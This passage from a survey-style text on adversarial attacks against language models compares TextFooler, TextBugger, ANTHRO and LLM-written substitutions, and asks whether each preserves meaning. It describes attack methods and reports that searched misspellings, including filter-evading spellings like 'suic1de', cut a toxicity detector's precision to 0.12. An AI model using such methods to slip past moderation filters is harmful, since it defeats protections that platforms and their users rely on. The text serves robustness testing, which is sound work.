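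For this filter, TextFooler also compares each new version of the text with the previous one instead of the original, so several small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original and kept the same minimum similarity, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

### What remains after stricter checks

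Morris and colleagues asked people which changes preserved meaning, and used the answers to raise TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT then fell by 71 to 88 percentage points across five datasets. On Yelp reviews, it fell from 93.2% to 5.3%, while the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.05 to 3.94 out of 5.

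The stricter version of TextFooler also produced more natural-looking film reviews than the original. Readers who had to tell real sentences from altered ones were right 58.8% of the time with the stricter version and 69.2% with the original, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The word filter accounted for most of the drop in success rates. Without it, they rose again to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised them by less than two points. However, Hauser and colleagues found that strict limits reject some substitutions that readers accept.

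The grammar checker probably had little effect because it misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items, the same checker found only 0.97 errors per item. Many of the substitutions that survive the strict version of TextFooler are therefore ungrammatical forms of the original word. One of them changed *film* to *films* in *Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd*. The result looks like a learner's error, and it changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

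Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human readers as the final filter. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, is a harder version of five standard language tasks. They created most of its examples by attacking BERT and RoBERTa models, and then selected them in two stages:

1. A program kept only examples that fooled all the attacked models. It also rejected word substitutions that changed more than 15% of a text, and chose the altered sentences closest to the originals.
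2. Five people labelled each remaining example. It stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original.

For every attack, fewer than 11% of the texts both fooled the model and passed these checks. The paper's summary overstates the human evidence when it says that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The program had already removed 60% to 80% of the examples, many of them because they did not fool every model. Readers disagreed too much on about 30% to 40% of the examples they saw and gave a different label to about 20% to 30%, so they rejected about 50% to 70% in total.

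Wang, Xu and colleagues kept misspelled words as long as readers agreed on the label. Readers agreed more for TextBugger, the typo-based attack, than for TextFooler. The table shows annotator agreement before the human filter, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.24 | 0.53 |
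| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Readers can usually work out a misspelled word, but a wrong word that is spelled correctly gives them no hint of what the writer meant. Enough typos also destroy meaning, however. Liu and colleagues found that prompts kept their core content in 88.3% of cases at a typo rate of 10%, 76.7% at 40% and 63.3% at 70%. The last figure is within the range for their simulated learner English.

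### Substitutions and letter swaps in translation

Unlike a label, a translation can change by degrees, so Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, measure how much meaning an attack destroys in both the original sentence and its translation. To attack systems that translated TED talks into English, they searched for the three word replacements in each sentence that were predicted to do the most harm. A replacement could be any word in the vocabulary, one of the original word's ten nearest neighbours, or a misspelling with swapped letters.

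For the French *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?"), only the letter swap, which changed the first word to *Puorquoi*, preserved the meaning. The unrestricted search replaced that word with *construisant* ("building"), and the nearest-neighbour search replaced it with *interrogez* ("interrogate").

To score the changes, Michel and colleagues used chrF, which compares two texts by the short sequences of letters they share and runs from 0 to 100. An attack succeeds if

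similarity of the altered source to the original + percentage drop in the translation's score > 100.

The translation must lose more than the source did. The table gives the results for their most modern French system, with sums calculated from the published scores.

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Drop in translation score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 72.7 | 25.3 | 97.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.5 | 18.6 | 95.2 |
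| Swapped letters | 88.0 | 17.9 | 105.8 |

The unrestricted search damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source even more. Nearest neighbours preserved only slightly more of the source. Only letter swaps had an average sum consistently above 100 across the three languages and four types of system.

The scoring measure, chrF, favours letter swaps, however, because *Puorquoi* shares more letters with *Pourquoi* than any synonym would. Michel and colleagues chose chrF because it agreed best with human ratings overall, but the correlation was weaker for letter swaps (0.38) than for nearest neighbours (0.61). On a measure that recognises synonyms, nearest neighbours preserved the source better than letter swaps in Czech and German, though not in French. The ranking of these two methods is therefore less certain than the failure of the unrestricted search.

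### Spellings collected from people

A program can also take its misspellings from human-written text. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents ANTHRO, which collected more than 600,000 spellings from about 18 million texts, many of them abusive online comments. It groups words that sound alike, so a search for *dirty* also finds *dirrrty*, and then limits how many edits can separate a spelling from the original word. To attack a model, it tries these spellings in place of the most important words and keeps the ones that hurt the model's predictions most.

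They compared ANTHRO with TextBugger, which generates typos from fixed rules. Readers saw both altered versions of a toxic comment and chose the one that better preserved the meaning or looked more human. Each score below is an average of about 50 answers, where 0.5 means no preference and higher values favour ANTHRO.

| Question | Paid online workers | Professional annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Which better preserves the meaning? | 0.82 | 0.75 |
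| Which is more likely to come from a person? | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Readers found ANTHRO's *faiilure* easier to understand than TextBugger's *faioure*, and thought *stuupid* looked more like a genuine typo than *sutpid*. Some searched Reddit to see whether anyone used a particular spelling.

In a similar large-scale check, Le, Lee and colleagues generated misspellings of more than 3,000 offensive words and looked for them in 34 million comments on online news. They found 55.7% of ANTHRO's spellings but only 7.1% of TextBugger's. ANTHRO had an advantage because its sources included another set of news comments. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary vocabulary, because people have more reason to disguise an insult than a word like *Tuesday*.

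A spelling that a person wrote can still be the wrong replacement, because ANTHRO doesn't check what the writer meant. Its rules treat *d* and *t* as the same sound, so if *bat* appeared in the collected texts, it would count as a spelling of *bad* with the usual settings.

Many of the spellings are also deliberate. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a searchable database of these spellings, with examples such as *democRATs*, which adds an insult, and *suic1de*, which can get past a platform's filters. People do write them, but not by accident, and spellings meant to evade a filter are not natural noise. A moderation system has to handle them, but a translation or tutoring service will receive ordinary typos far more often.

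Results also depend on how a tester chooses spellings from the collection. When Le, Lee and colleagues inserted ANTHRO's spellings at random into toxic comments, the precision of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the text altered and to 0.82 with half altered. When they searched for the spellings that harmed the detector most, and included TextBugger's spellings, precision fell to 0.12.

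### Language models as writers and checkers

Recent work often uses the older attacks without checking whether they preserve meaning. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of how well language models judge long answers, describes TextFooler's substitutes as synonyms that preserve the original meaning. It found that character edits lowered GPT-4o's performance by 9% to 10%. It concludes that such models are more vulnerable to spelling changes than to equivalent words, but this depends on TextFooler's substitutes being equivalent to the words they replace.

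Word substitutions can make a text sound unnatural or change its meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks language models that review scientific papers, has examples of both. TextFooler replaced *model* with *paragon*, and BERT-Attack changed *implicit relation discovery* to *explicit relation discovery*, which reverses a technical claim. A good reviewer might well respond differently to a paper after the second change.

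A language model can choose better substitutes because it takes the whole sentence into account. For comparison, *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses a method that prompts a model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning. If the tested model's answer doesn't change, the program tries again, up to about twenty times. Repeated attempts make the instruction to keep the meaning less reliable. If 10% of the rewrites lost the meaning, twenty attempts would have an 88% chance of producing at least one such rewrite, and those rewrites are the most likely to change the answer.

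Rewrites by a language model still need checking. *Q-FAKER* (2025) has a language model write adversarial sentences, then asks ChatGPT and four human raters to judge them. It reports that the sentences largely keep their meaning and sound natural, but four raters is a small number compared with the larger studies.

Using a language model as the only checker could let many bad examples through. In *YESciEval* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama graded answers to scientific questions. Its grades for normal answers generally agreed with human judgement, but it graded deliberately corrupted answers too favourably, even when the corruption was extreme. A tester can measure this bias by mixing in examples known to be bad, as Hauser and colleagues did with their human readers.

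### When an unnatural input still reveals a weakness

Test inputs don't have to look natural to be useful, as long as the right answer is still clear. Jia and Liang's distractor sentences were unlikely additions to an encyclopedia article, but they revealed that many models matched words without checking the facts. When TextFooler changed *Great character interaction* to *Gargantuan character interaction*, BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative. The new wording is odd but hardly negative, so this looks like a real mistake. The review with the *sappy motorbike* isn't evidence of a mistake, because its right answer is no longer clear.

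AdvGLUE shows that language models still make real mistakes on carefully checked examples. On the TextFooler examples that passed its filters, a single reader agreed with the majority label 83% to 98% of the time, depending on the task. BERT scored 42.0% on average and DeBERTa, the best model overall, scored 65.1%. The benchmark contains only examples that had already fooled several similar models, so these scores don't show how often the models fail in general.

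How natural a hostile input needs to be depends on who will read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news has to convince people as well as get past a detector. Morris and colleagues give the opposite example of illegally shared copies of documents, whose readers know that someone has altered the text and don't mind as long as they can understand it.

A test of robustness to natural noise is stricter, because the weakness must also appear in text that people write by accident. The swap from *film* to *films* comes close, since learners often confuse singular and plural. Many other substitutions seem to cause errors because the model has rarely seen the new word. In the news items that Hauser and colleagues used, the words that TextFooler replaced typically appeared 736 times in the training text, and their substitutes 18 times. Poor handling of rare words is a real weakness, and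 people do use rare words. To see whether it matters in practice, a tester could collect human-written reviews that contain the same rare words and check whether the model makes more mistakes on them.

Training on invalid examples can also harm a model. Michel and colleagues trained a French translation system only on sentences from the unrestricted search, paired with the original translations. Its score on clean text fell from 55.7 to 53.4, and it became slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps. A system trained on letter swaps scored 55.6 on clean text, and the damage from letter-swap attacks fell by a third.
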